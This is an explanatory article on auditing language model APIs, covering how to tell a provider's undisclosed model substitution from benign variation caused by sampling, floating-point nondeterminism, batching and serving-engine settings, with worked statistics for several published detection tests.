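# Telling real model changes from benign variation when auditing a language model API

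## What an API audit compares and how it can go wrong

A language model API is a paid service that lets a program send text to a language model on someone else's computers and get text back. The customer chooses a model by name and pays that model's price. Some customers buy from the company that developed the model, others from a cloud host or a relay, which is a reseller that passes requests on to another provider's model. None of them can watch the model run, so an API audit tries to establish whether it is the advertised one by sending questions and comparing the answers.

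Users have reason to check which model is answering, because a provider can charge for a large model, quietly substitute a smaller one that costs less to run, and keep the difference. A provider may also switch models for a more innocent reason, sending requests to a less busy variant when one version of a model is overloaded (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*).

An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a named model to paying users. The auditor compares the audited endpoint, the one under suspicion, with a reference endpoint, which may be the developer's own service or a copy of the model on the auditor's machine. Even an endpoint that serves the correct model will nearly always give somewhat different answers if sent the same prompts again, so the auditor has to judge whether the two endpoints' answers differ by more than benign variation would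 explain.

### How a model turns scores into text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. With zᵢ for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

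P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and only three continuations matter: Canberra with a logit of 2, Sydney with 1 and Melbourne with 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises Canberra to 87%, and raising it to 2 cuts Canberra to 51%. At temperature 1, ten calls in a row would all begin with Canberra less than 2% of the time, although nothing about the model has changed. The formula breaks down at temperature 0, where by convention the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

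Providers adjust sampling in other ways. A cut-off such as top-p discards the least likely tokens before sampling, and a presence penalty lowers the score of any token that has already appeared in the text.

### What an API user can see

The user always sees the text. Some endpoints also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the model's probabilities for a handful of the most likely tokens at each position. These carry far more information than the single sampled token, but they are often unavailable. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) got them from 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. In March 2025 Cai and colleagues listed OpenAI and DeepSeek as returning the top 20, and Anthropic and AWS Bedrock as returning none.

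An auditor cannot see the weights, the serving software, any hidden system prompt (standing instructions the provider puts before the user's text) or how requests are routed between machines or models. Providers are also phasing out controls that once helped auditors. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference still documents a seed for repeatable sampling and a "system fingerprint" that identifies the backend configuration, but OpenAI has deprecated both and does not guarantee determinism. According to Anthropic's *MessageCreateParams* reference, models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any temperature other than 1.0. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's own API returns an error, but the OpenRouter gateway ignores the setting, so an auditor who requests temperature 0 through OpenRouter may wrongly believe that random sampling is off.

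### Two different audits

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) distinguishes between testing whether an endpoint matches a reference now and testing whether it still matches its own past. In both cases, the auditor collects two samples of answers and uses the same statistics to test whether they could have come from the same distribution. The first sample comes from the reference in one case and from the endpoint's earlier answers in the other.

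What an audit result means depends on whether the endpoint is compared with a reference or with its own past outputs. Comparison with a reference can expose an endpoint that has served the wrong model since its first day. But the auditor needs a reference they can trust, and two honest providers of the same model may well run it with different settings. Comparison with the past needs no outside reference, and the baseline already reflects the provider's settings. Chauvin and colleagues use this approach, requesting a single token and its log-probabilities from endpoints every hour. But if the endpoint was serving the wrong model when monitoring began, the baseline is wrong too, so stable results don't show which model is being served. They also don't try to distinguish a new model from new graphics processors, arguing that any systematic shift can harm reproducibility and that providers should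 disclose it. This is reasonable for a user who needs stable behaviour, but detecting a shift is not enough to support an allegation that the provider substituted the model.

### Four causes of a difference

Random sampling is the most familiar source of benign variation. A user who asks twice for a cat name might get "Miso" and then "Juniper" because the model samples each answer at random.

Numerical nondeterminism remains even when the auditor turns sampling off. Servers process requests in batches with other customers' requests and spread them over different hardware, so the arithmetic for the same request can vary slightly between calls. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a small numerical difference can swap their order, and everything after that token may then differ. Anthropic's reference states that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0. When Chauvin and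 colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the returned log-probabilities fluctuated around their averages.

The deployment configuration covers the settings around the model: temperature, cut-offs, penalties, system prompt, serving software, numerical precision and any wrapper, meaning text or software that the provider places around the user's request. For instance, a shop's help desk might run the advertised model with an instruction to be brief and polite, which makes its answers shorter than the developer's. The configuration can also change while the model name stays the same. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for 3 November state that text from three already released models, including Claude Opus 4.7, carries a watermark (a statistical pattern in the choice of words) on certain platforms. An auditor who compared answers from before and after the watermark went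 live could find a real difference even though the model had not changed. Answers to short factual questions should be affected least, since Android Authority reports that Anthropic reduces the watermark in factual passages.

The last cause is a changed or substituted model, which is what the audit is meant to detect. For example, a customer pays for a flagship model but gets answers from a small one in the same family. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) distinguishes full substitution, where another model answers every request, from dilution, where another model answers only some. The substitution rate is the share of requests that another model answers.

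The border between the last two causes is partly a matter of choice, and researchers draw it in different places. Quantization, storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision to make it cheaper to run, is especially hard to classify. Cai and colleagues treat an undisclosed 8-bit version as a substitution. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes 8-bit and even 4-bit versions among the legitimate configurations that its threshold has to tolerate. Zhang, Zhang and Qin leave temperature changes out of their audit, reasoning that a gateway billing by the token earns nothing extra from them. An auditor has to decide which configurations to accept before collecting data, because benign variation is whatever comes from those configurations. Without that decision, the audit will count even a harmless system prompt as fraud.

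### Three mismatches against eight

In a hypothetical audit, the auditor has 100 probes, which are questions used to compare endpoints, and a stored answer to each from the reference endpoint. One probe might ask for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, a question that *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses with a stored answer of 126 °C and a tolerance of 3 degrees. The auditor sends all 100 questions to the reference endpoint again, and 3 answers don't match the stored ones. This 3% mismatch rate is the reference's self-noise. The auditor then sends the same questions to the audited endpoint, and 8 answers don't match.

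Eight is more than twice three, which looks bad. The null hypothesis is the claim the audit tries to reject, here that the audited endpoint serves the advertised model. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. (It is not the probability that the provider is honest, a common misreading.) To compute one, the auditor needs to know how often an honest endpoint mismatches, and three failures in a hundred pin that down only loosely. If each probe fails independently and at the same rate, the binomial distribution gives these values:

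| Assumed mismatch rate of an honest endpoint | Chance of 8 or more mismatches in 100 |
|---|---|
| 3%, exactly as observed | 1% |
| 6% | 25% |
| 9.7%, the 99% upper bound | 76% |

The second row is plausible, because a reference with a true self-noise of 6% would show three or fewer mismatches in about one run out of seven. The third row follows the more cautious rule of Fang and colleagues, who assume the highest rate that is plausible given the reference's record. At that rate, 9.7%, three or fewer mismatches would occur only 1% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which treats both counts as uncertain, gives a one-sided p-value of about 11%. The same two counts can therefore be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on how well the auditor knows the reference's self-noise.

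An audit's false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an honest endpoint, and its power is the probability that it flags an endpoint that has really changed. Suppose the auditor treats the 3% as the true self-noise and wants a false-alarm rate below 5%. The auditor then flags at 7 or more mismatches, but if the true self-noise is 6%, this rule flags an honest endpoint 39% of the time. Under the cautious bound, the auditor flags only at 16 or more. That threshold still detects a substitute with a 20% mismatch rate in 87% of audits, but it detects one with an 8% mismatch rate in less than 1%. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while sending more probes and querying the reference more often can reduce both.

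A firmer rejection would not reveal the cause either. For example, a relay might send 10% of requests to a cheap model that mismatches on 60% of the probes, and the rest to the real model, which mismatches on 3%. The expected count is 8.7 mismatches in 100 probes. An endpoint that always serves the real model, but with a system prompt that changes a few answers, could easily produce the same number.

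### Why a false alarm costs so much

A flag usually has consequences outside the audit. Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, flagged 11 of them and published the companies' names. To limit false alarms, they accepted two numerical precisions as honest, tested at the 1% level, and failed an endpoint only if at least half of ten repeated tests rejected it. Fang and colleagues also flagged real endpoints but withheld the platforms' names, and they describe a flag as a statistical inconsistency whose cause must be established with independent evidence. They treat the false-alarm rate as their primary safety measure because a false accusation can seriously harm an honest provider. The provider can lose customers and has little means of proving its innocence, whereas the next audit may still catch a substitution that this one misses.

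False alarms can affect a model developer's own endpoint as well as those of obscure resellers. When Mei and colleagues left penalty settings out of the configurations used to set their threshold, their audit flagged the developer's endpoint 27% of the time in one test setting. They had found in an earlier study that this endpoint applies a presence penalty of about 1.5, which the configurations they treated as honest did not cover. When they included penalties, the highest false-alarm rate among the ordinary honest endpoints in that setting fell to 3.5%.

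An audit that never flags anything raises no false alarms, but it is useless because it also misses every real change. Any claim about an audit's false-alarm rate should therefore include its power, the probability that it detects a real change.

### The order of work

The 3-against-8 example goes wrong mainly because the auditor looked at the audited endpoint before knowing enough about the reference. A sounder audit runs in this order:

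1. Choose the probes, and fix what counts as a mismatch. A good probe gets a stable answer from the reference and a different one from likely substitutes.
2. Measure self-noise by querying the reference repeatedly, including under the configurations that the auditor has agreed to accept.
3. Set the threshold from those measurements, before scoring a single answer from the audited endpoint. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the threshold that gives the expected verdict.
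4. Repeat the audit, allowing for the fact that every extra test is another chance of a false alarm.
5. Investigate any flag. Check for a changed setting or a stale reference, and collect evidence of another kind before naming a cause or a company.

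## Why the same model answers the same request differently

When an endpoint answers identical requests differently, random sampling usually accounts for most of the variation. The rest comes from how servers do arithmetic.

### Sampling between two close tokens

Suppose two tokens, A and B, have much higher logits than all the others, and A's logit is 0.1 higher than B's. The softmax formula then gives A a probability of

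p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 / T))

and gives B the remaining 1 − p. Two independent runs agree if both draw A or both draw B, so the chance of agreement is p² + (1 − p)². If an answer contains ten such choices, two runs produce the same text only if they agree on all ten, so the last column raises that chance to the tenth power.

| Temperature | Probability of A | Probability of B | Two runs agree on one choice | Two runs agree on ten choices |
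|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 50.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

Even a temperature of 0.1 removes little of the randomness when two tokens are this close. But many choices are not close. If A led by 5 instead of 0.1, two runs at temperature 1 would pick the same token 98.7% of the time. How much an answer varies therefore depends on how many close choices it contains, and a page of prose has more of them than a date or a name.

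*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports how often repeated runs of the same request produced distinct texts on two older models, gpt-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, about 99% of runs produced a distinct text on both models. At temperature 0, the share fell to 24% for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Like recent Claude models, some models from other providers don't let the auditor turn sampling off. In tests for *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), both OpenAI models also rejected the temperature setting, while the Gemini endpoints accepted but ignored it. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenRouter ignores the setting for OpenAI's reasoning models too. DeepSeek's documentation describes similar behavior for its reasoning model. Every audit of such endpoints includes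 sampling noise, whatever temperature the auditor requests.

### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

At temperature 0, identical logits would always give identical text, but the logits vary slightly from call to call. Computers store these numbers with limited digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total.

For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1230, 4, 4 and 4, depending on how it groups them. Working from left to right, it gets 1234, rounds to 1230, and repeats this twice, ending with 1230. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair rounds to 1230 and the second gives 8, and the total of 1238 rounds to 1240. The exact answer is 1242. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token.

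The order of addition depends partly on how many requests other customers are sending. The server runs each batch of requests through small GPU programs called kernels. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that adds four numbers for each request. If the batch holds only one request, the kernel splits the sum between two processors to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If it holds four, each processor can work on whole requests, so the kernel adds a + b + c + d from left to right. These are the two orders in the example above. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the auditor can't see or control.

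This explanation draws heavily on *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. He pointed out that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get the same result to the last bit. He also noted that the kernels in a typical language model don't depend on which parallel processor finishes first, although many people had blamed the variation on that unpredictable order. A server given exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers, but each customer controls only one request in the set, so the answers look random to them.

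Besides batch size, *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists several other things that can change between calls. A server may process a long prompt in pieces of varying size, or reuse stored work from an earlier request that began with the same text. This reuse matters to auditors because they send the same probes repeatedly, and the first copy of a probe may require a full computation while later copies reuse part of it. When Qin and colleagues compared fresh and reused computations on Llama 3.1 8B, using the default settings of the serving engine vLLM, the logits matched exactly in only 3 of 14 cases. Matching every logit exactly is a much stricter test than matching the text, so most of those differences may never change what the user sees.

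Hardware can also change the answer, since successive requests may reach different machines. Yuan, Li and colleagues found that changing the number or type of GPUs could alter answers at temperature 0 (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025).

### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

An experiment in He's post shows how a tiny numerical difference spreads. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

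The self-noise an auditor measures from these 1,000 answers, all from the same model on the same server, depends on what counts as a mismatch. Two answers picked at random match in full less than 8% of the time, because no single text makes up more than 7.8% of the total, so self-noise is above 92%. If the auditor compares only the wording of the birthplace, two answers agree 98.4% of the time. If the auditor accepts both wordings as correct, they always agree, and self-noise is zero.

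The rare wording also shows why a few identical answers don't prove that an endpoint is deterministic. An auditor who sent this prompt five times would have a 96% chance of getting "Queens" every time. If an endpoint changes its answer with probability q on each run, the chance of seeing no change in five runs is (1 − q)⁵, which stays above 5% until q reaches 45%. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* gives the same limit for its five-run tests. An auditor would need 59 identical runs to rule out a 5% rate of change with 95% confidence.

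In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B repeatedly on a single prompt at temperature 0. At step 280, one logit was 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in another. This difference reversed the order of two competing tokens, and the texts differed from there on. The model was using bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the logit had moved by the smallest amount the format allows in that range.

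In this case, the server was handling one request at a time, so no batch was involved. The variation disappeared when Qi and colleagues disabled an attention kernel from Nvidia's cuDNN library and a reduced-precision arithmetic mode. They didn't establish what inside the kernel caused it. Changing batch sizes may well explain most of the variation on busy servers, as He argued, but a server with no other customers can still answer the same request differently.

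Coarse rounding also creates exact ties. In bfloat16, two logits near 24 that differ by 0.1 end up either equal or 0.125 apart. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) attribute the many ties they found on commercial endpoints to rounding and numerical noise, and use those ties as sensitive probes for model changes. They also found that many endpoints behave differently at temperature 0 than at temperatures just above it, and suspect that some software treats 0 as a special case.

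Lowering the temperature reduces sampling noise, but it makes close choices more sensitive to rounding. Suppose rounding lowers A's logit in the first example by 0.125, from 0.1 above B's to 0.025 below it. At temperature 1, A's probability falls from 52.5% to 49.4%, a change few audits would notice. At temperature 0.01, it falls from 99.995% to 7.6%, and at temperature 0, the answer switches from A to B.

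Rounding has little effect where the model is confident. At temperature T, a small change d in one token's logit changes that token's probability p by roughly p(1 − p)d / T. When T is 1, a change of 0.125 moves a probability of 50% by about 3 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only about 0.1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that fit this pattern, with a significant effect for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one near 0 or 1.

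### How often batching changes the text

Qi and colleagues also tested batching by keeping one request fixed and varying the others in its batch, ten times in each of 1,316 combinations of model, GPU, question and batch size. With ordinary batching at temperature 0, two runs produced the same text, up to 500 tokens long, 52.59% of the time. The 20 highest logits matched exactly at every step in 35.93% of pairs. In a smaller test with Gemma 3 4B split across two GPUs, agreement on the text fell from 100% for a batch of one to 72.4%, 43.6% and 21.8% for batches of two, four and eight.

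These figures come from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and a simple form of batching, so they don't predict the self-noise of a large commercial endpoint. They also count any difference in wording. In a separate check, Qi and colleagues gave a model 188 requests that required a function call, and the call changed in only two of them. Numerical noise should therefore be much lower in an audit that compares short, structured answers than in one that compares long texts word for word.

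### The same weights on different serving engines

A serving engine is the program that loads a model's weights and generates text from them. Two honest providers can run the same weights on different engines, and an auditor's local copy may use yet another. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested how much the engine matters by comparing five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) with a reference implementation, Hugging Face's transformers library. They ran five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks, and kept the weights, prompts, GPU and 16-bit precision the same. They set the temperature to 0 and sent each engine one request at a time, which removed the effect of batching. They repeated every test with twelve random seeds.

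The largest gap, an extreme case, was 16.6 percentage points. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, correctly answered 78.47% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark on the reference, but only 61.87% on Ollama. For Qwen3 30B, the best and worst engines differed by less than 0.1 points on the same benchmark.

Accuracy hides much of the disagreement, because an engine can lose some correct answers and gain others. In the most extreme case, Ollama's final answer differed from the reference's on 27.37% of the 1,319 questions. Pape and colleagues found that the disagreement rate often exceeded the difference in accuracy. A mismatch test compares individual answers, so it can flag an honest endpoint whose benchmark score is almost identical to the reference's.

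To find the causes, Pape and colleagues changed one feature of an engine at a time. The table gives some of their results for the DeepSeek model. GPQA is a set of 198 difficult science questions, so each question is worth about half a percentage point.

| Engine and change | Benchmark | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama: remove a hidden start token | GSM8K | +7.35 |
| Ollama: turn off the default repetition penalty | GSM8K | +11.67 |
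| LMDeploy: remove a hidden start token | GSM8K | +4.70 |
| Ollama: stop reusing stored work on prompts | GPQA | +3.54 |
| LMDeploy: use the reference's rule for exact ties | GPQA | −3.54 |
| vLLM: turn off CUDA graphs, a speed optimization | GPQA | −1.52 |

The GSM8K rows concern engine defaults. Ollama added a special start-of-text token to prompts that already had one, even when the researchers set it to leave the prompt unchanged. It also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens and interfered with its step-by-step reasoning. The gains from correcting the two defaults add up to more than the 16.6-point gap, so their effects must overlap. Anyone who controls the engine can correct defaults like these, but an API customer may not know about them.

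The optimizations in the GPQA rows change the arithmetic. None consistently raised or lowered accuracy across models and benchmarks. Some individual answers changed even where accuracy stayed exactly the same.

### Random drift and fixed differences

For an audit, the most important property of a source of variation is whether it changes from call to call. Random drift, such as the effect of a changing batch, pushes some answers one way and some another. If two endpoints have the same drift, their measured mismatch rates get closer as the auditor sends more queries. A hidden start token affects every call, so by sending more queries the auditor only measures its effect more precisely.

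When two endpoints run the same model with different engine settings, a larger audit can be more misleading than a small one. Suppose the reference has a true mismatch rate of 3%, and an honest endpoint has a true rate of 8% because its engine applies a different penalty. With 100 independent queries to each endpoint, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a difference. (A standard error is the typical size of the random error in the measured gap.) With 1,000 queries to each, the gap is about 4.9 standard errors. A test that allows only for random variation will almost certainly detect this real difference and flag the honest endpoint, even though the model is the same.

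Numerical differences between engines can also stay the same from run to run. On GPQA, Qwen3 4B scored 38.89% on llama.cpp and 35.86% on the reference, and neither score varied across the twelve seeds. The hidden start token and the repetition penalty don't explain this gap, because Qwen3 4B doesn't use a start token and the penalty came from Ollama. llama.cpp probably does its arithmetic differently from the reference, in the same way every time. Pape and colleagues point out that repeated runs can measure the variation within one engine but cannot remove systematic differences between engines.

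A local reference copy that handles one request at a time on an idle machine may return identical outputs every time, giving a self-noise of zero. A busy commercial endpoint's outputs will vary even with the same weights, so an auditor who used the local figure as the standard would treat every rounding difference as evidence of substitution. Running the copy under realistic load gives a better estimate of random drift, and running it on several engines gives some idea of the fixed differences between them.

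Variation between answers may also depend on when the queries are sent. Queries sent within a few seconds of each other run under similar server load, and perhaps on the same GPUs, so their answers may agree more than answers collected over a week. Spreading the queries across different hours and days gives a better estimate of normal variation.

### What deterministic serving offers

He's post also proposed fixing this with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a deterministic mode for SGLang, another widely used engine.

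These modes work well in some setups and poorly in others. Qin and colleagues tested both modes, each with two attention kernels. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four setups produced identical logits in every comparison. The fourth, in SGLang, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between logits computed during generation and logits computed by reading the same text as a prompt. On Gemma 3 4B, all four setups had mismatches in every category of test. Qin and colleagues don't consider every mismatch a bug, since the modes may not be designed to cover all these cases. Their own engine, Vosti, has a formal proof of determinism and passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

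Determinism also makes serving slower. In He's first version, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even with an improved attention kernel. Qi and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled response time, and Zhao and colleagues measured drops of up to 74% in the text a server can generate per second. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that a single request that needed determinism could force the whole batch, including other customers' requests, onto slower kernels and cut output by 56%.

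Newer methods have less overhead. BlockLock fixes the layout of the batch and keeps the standard kernels, and it added only 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's response time in batches of four. As overhead falls, more providers may offer deterministic serving, but an outside auditor can seldom rely on it today because the provider has to turn it on, and Gond and colleagues describe its use as largely limited to debugging and verification. The guarantees of CoRun and BlockLock also apply only within one fixed deployment. A different type of GPU, a new kernel version or a model split across more GPUs can change the logits again, and an API customer usually can't tell when this happens.

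Even a deterministic endpoint may not match the reference. Two providers could each return the same answer every time and still disagree with each other, because their hardware adds numbers in different orders. The difference between them would then be fixed instead of random. An auditor who controls the reference copy can use a deterministic mode to trace the cause of a particular mismatch, but should turn it off when measuring self-noise, because it hides the variation that the audit has to allow for.

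## Choosing probes and a measure of difference

A probe that is sensitive to small model changes is usually sensitive to benign variation too, because an auditor sees a model's weights only through their effect on the logits. If a probe reacts to a tiny shift in the logits, it will react whether the shift came from new weights, a different GPU or a hidden system prompt.

Nearly every model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, so this question has almost no self-noise but is useless for telling models apart. A request for a short story produces different stories from different models, but also from the same model on every call, so the auditor needs many stories to learn what is typical. The methods below either search for questions with stable but distinctive answers, or use questions with noisy answers and compare how often each answer occurs.

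### Comparing whole texts

Gao and colleagues compared long answers. In their main tests, each of 25 prompts contained a 100-character fragment of a Wikipedia article, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They collected an average of ten continuations per prompt from each endpoint. Two such texts almost never match exactly, so the researchers measured similarity with a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which both texts have the same token.

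The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, then compares the similarity within each endpoint's answers with the similarity between endpoints:

MMD = (average similarity within the reference's answers) + (average similarity within the audited endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the audited endpoint answers "a cat sat" and "a dog sat". If each word is a token, the reference's two answers agree in 2 positions, and so do the audited endpoint's. The four pairs that match a reference answer with an audited one agree in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The estimated MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2, whereas two identical distributions would give zero on average.

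A permutation test shows whether an MMD of 2 is unusually large. If both endpoints serve the same distribution, it doesn't matter which answer came from which endpoint, so the auditor can shuffle the answers into new groups and recompute the MMD. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways, with MMDs of 2, −1 and −1. The real grouping gives the largest value, so the p-value is 1/3. Four answers can never give a p-value lower than that, so real audits use hundreds.

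With 250 answers from each endpoint, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the new examples were code and the probes were Wikipedia text. To compare models with different tokenizers, Gao and colleagues matched characters instead of tokens. The test then detected every swap between unrelated models, but only 75% of swaps between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

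The Hamming kernel is also sensitive to harmless changes in wording. If a wrapper makes the model open with "Certainly!", every later token shifts, and two otherwise identical texts may match at almost no positions.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the audited endpoint. The auditor uses a local copy of the advertised model to generate many answers to the same prompt, for example 100. The local copy then scores every answer by how unexpected its tokens are, using the logarithm of each token's rank among the possible next tokens, where rank 1 is the most likely.

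If 38 of the 100 local answers score lower than the audited answer, the audited answer's rank is 0.38. Random numbers break ties. Across many prompts, an endpoint serving the same model in the same way should produce ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. Another model's answers tend to contain tokens that are unlikely under the reference model, which pushes the ranks towards 1. A Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the ranks are from an even spread. The audit looks more like ordinary traffic because the auditor never has to repeat a prompt. However, it works only for models whose weights the auditor can run.

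Both tests check whether two distributions are identical, so a different temperature or system prompt can trigger them as easily as a different model. *API-TAIL* raises their thresholds to tolerate 16 to 19 honest configurations. With those thresholds and 200 requests, both tests had zero power to detect an endpoint that sent 10% of requests to another model. The text-similarity test had only two answers per prompt in that comparison, but it also had zero power at substitution rates as high as 25% in a separate check with ten answers per prompt and 11 honest configurations.

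### First-token log-probabilities

An auditor who can see log-probabilities needs far fewer samples. Suppose a model change raises one token's probability from 50% to 52%. An auditor who sees only text would need roughly 6,800 samples to detect this reliably, even if they knew the original 50% exactly. An auditor who sees log-probabilities would see the token's log-probability rise by 0.039. If numerical noise moves the reported value by about 0.02 from call to call, ten responses before the change and ten after it are enough to detect the change.

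Chauvin and colleagues built their log-probability tracking method on this advantage. They send a one-letter prompt, "x", ten times and request a single token of output. They then average each token's log-probability over the ten responses and compare the averages with those from an earlier set of ten:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i, and n is the number of different tokens that appear in either set. If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.56 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10, then S is (0.06 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.08. A permutation test shuffles the 20 responses to find how often numerical noise alone would give a value that large. Endpoints return only the most likely tokens, so when a token is missing from a response, the method assigns it the lowest log-probability in that response, since its true value can't be higher.

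To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues created 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. They scored each test by its AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher difference score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking had an average AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test and 0.878 for a test based on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. It also reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while Gao and colleagues' test reliably detected removal only when half the weights were gone.

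All the methods were worse at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly log-probability tracking would cost $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for the text-similarity test and $332 for the algebra questions. The main obstacle is that only 23% of endpoints return log-probabilities. Providers can also block the short requests this method uses. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

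The same precision makes the method a poor way to compare two hosts, because it can detect fixed rounding differences between their GPUs. It is better suited to comparing an endpoint with its own past, though a hardware upgrade can still trigger it.

### Border inputs

An auditor without access to log-probabilities can look for prompts on which a tiny change in the logits visibly changes the text. In their method B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues use border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token. They prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change in the weights becomes extremely easy to detect on a border input but nearly impossible to detect on any other prompt, because there the most likely token stays the same.

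Their signal-to-noise ratio expresses this result:

SNR² = (1/T²) · hᵀ Jᵀ Σ(p) J h

The vector h is the direction in which the weights change, and J h is the resulting change in each logit. Σ(p) is the covariance matrix of a single token draw, diag(p) − ppᵀ. Multiplied out, the expression is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities and divided by T². When only two tokens matter, it reduces to

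SNR² = p(1 − p) d² / T²

where p is the probability of one token and d is the change in the gap between the two logits. The number of samples needed to detect a small change is inversely proportional to SNR². The table gives p(1 − p) / T², the part that depends on the prompt and the temperature.

| Temperature | Exact tie | Logits 0.1 apart | Logits 1 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
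| 0.1 | 25 | 20 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.45 | almost 0 |

At temperature 1, a tie between logits offers almost no advantage. At 0.01, a tied prompt is 10,000 times as sensitive as it is at 1, while a prompt with logits 1 apart reveals almost nothing. Border inputs are therefore of little use on endpoints that fix the temperature at 1, as Anthropic's recent models do.

Chauvin and colleagues find border inputs by sending very short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Three samples include both answers 75% of the time when the two are equally likely, but only 27% of the time when the split is 90–10, so the search favors inputs with an even split. The search took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial endpoints. With up to 2,000 candidate prompts, it found at least one border input on 76% of 131 endpoints without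 paying for extra reasoning.

The basic test compares which tokens appear. The auditor samples a border input many times at the start to learn its possible answers, then a few more times later. The support-mismatch rule flags a change if any token appears in only one of the two sets of answers. If a change to the model breaks the tie between tokens, one of them stops appearing and the rule detects it.

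A token can also be missing by chance. If k tokens are equally likely, and the auditor takes n₁ samples at the start and n₂ later, the false-alarm rate is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

With two tied tokens, 50 initial samples and 3 later ones, the first term is negligible and the second is 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, the chance that three fair coin flips all land the same way. If the auditor monitors five such prompts and flags the endpoint when any one of them disagrees, the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. Uneven ties cause more false alarms. With a 90–10 split, a single prompt disagrees by chance 73% of the time.

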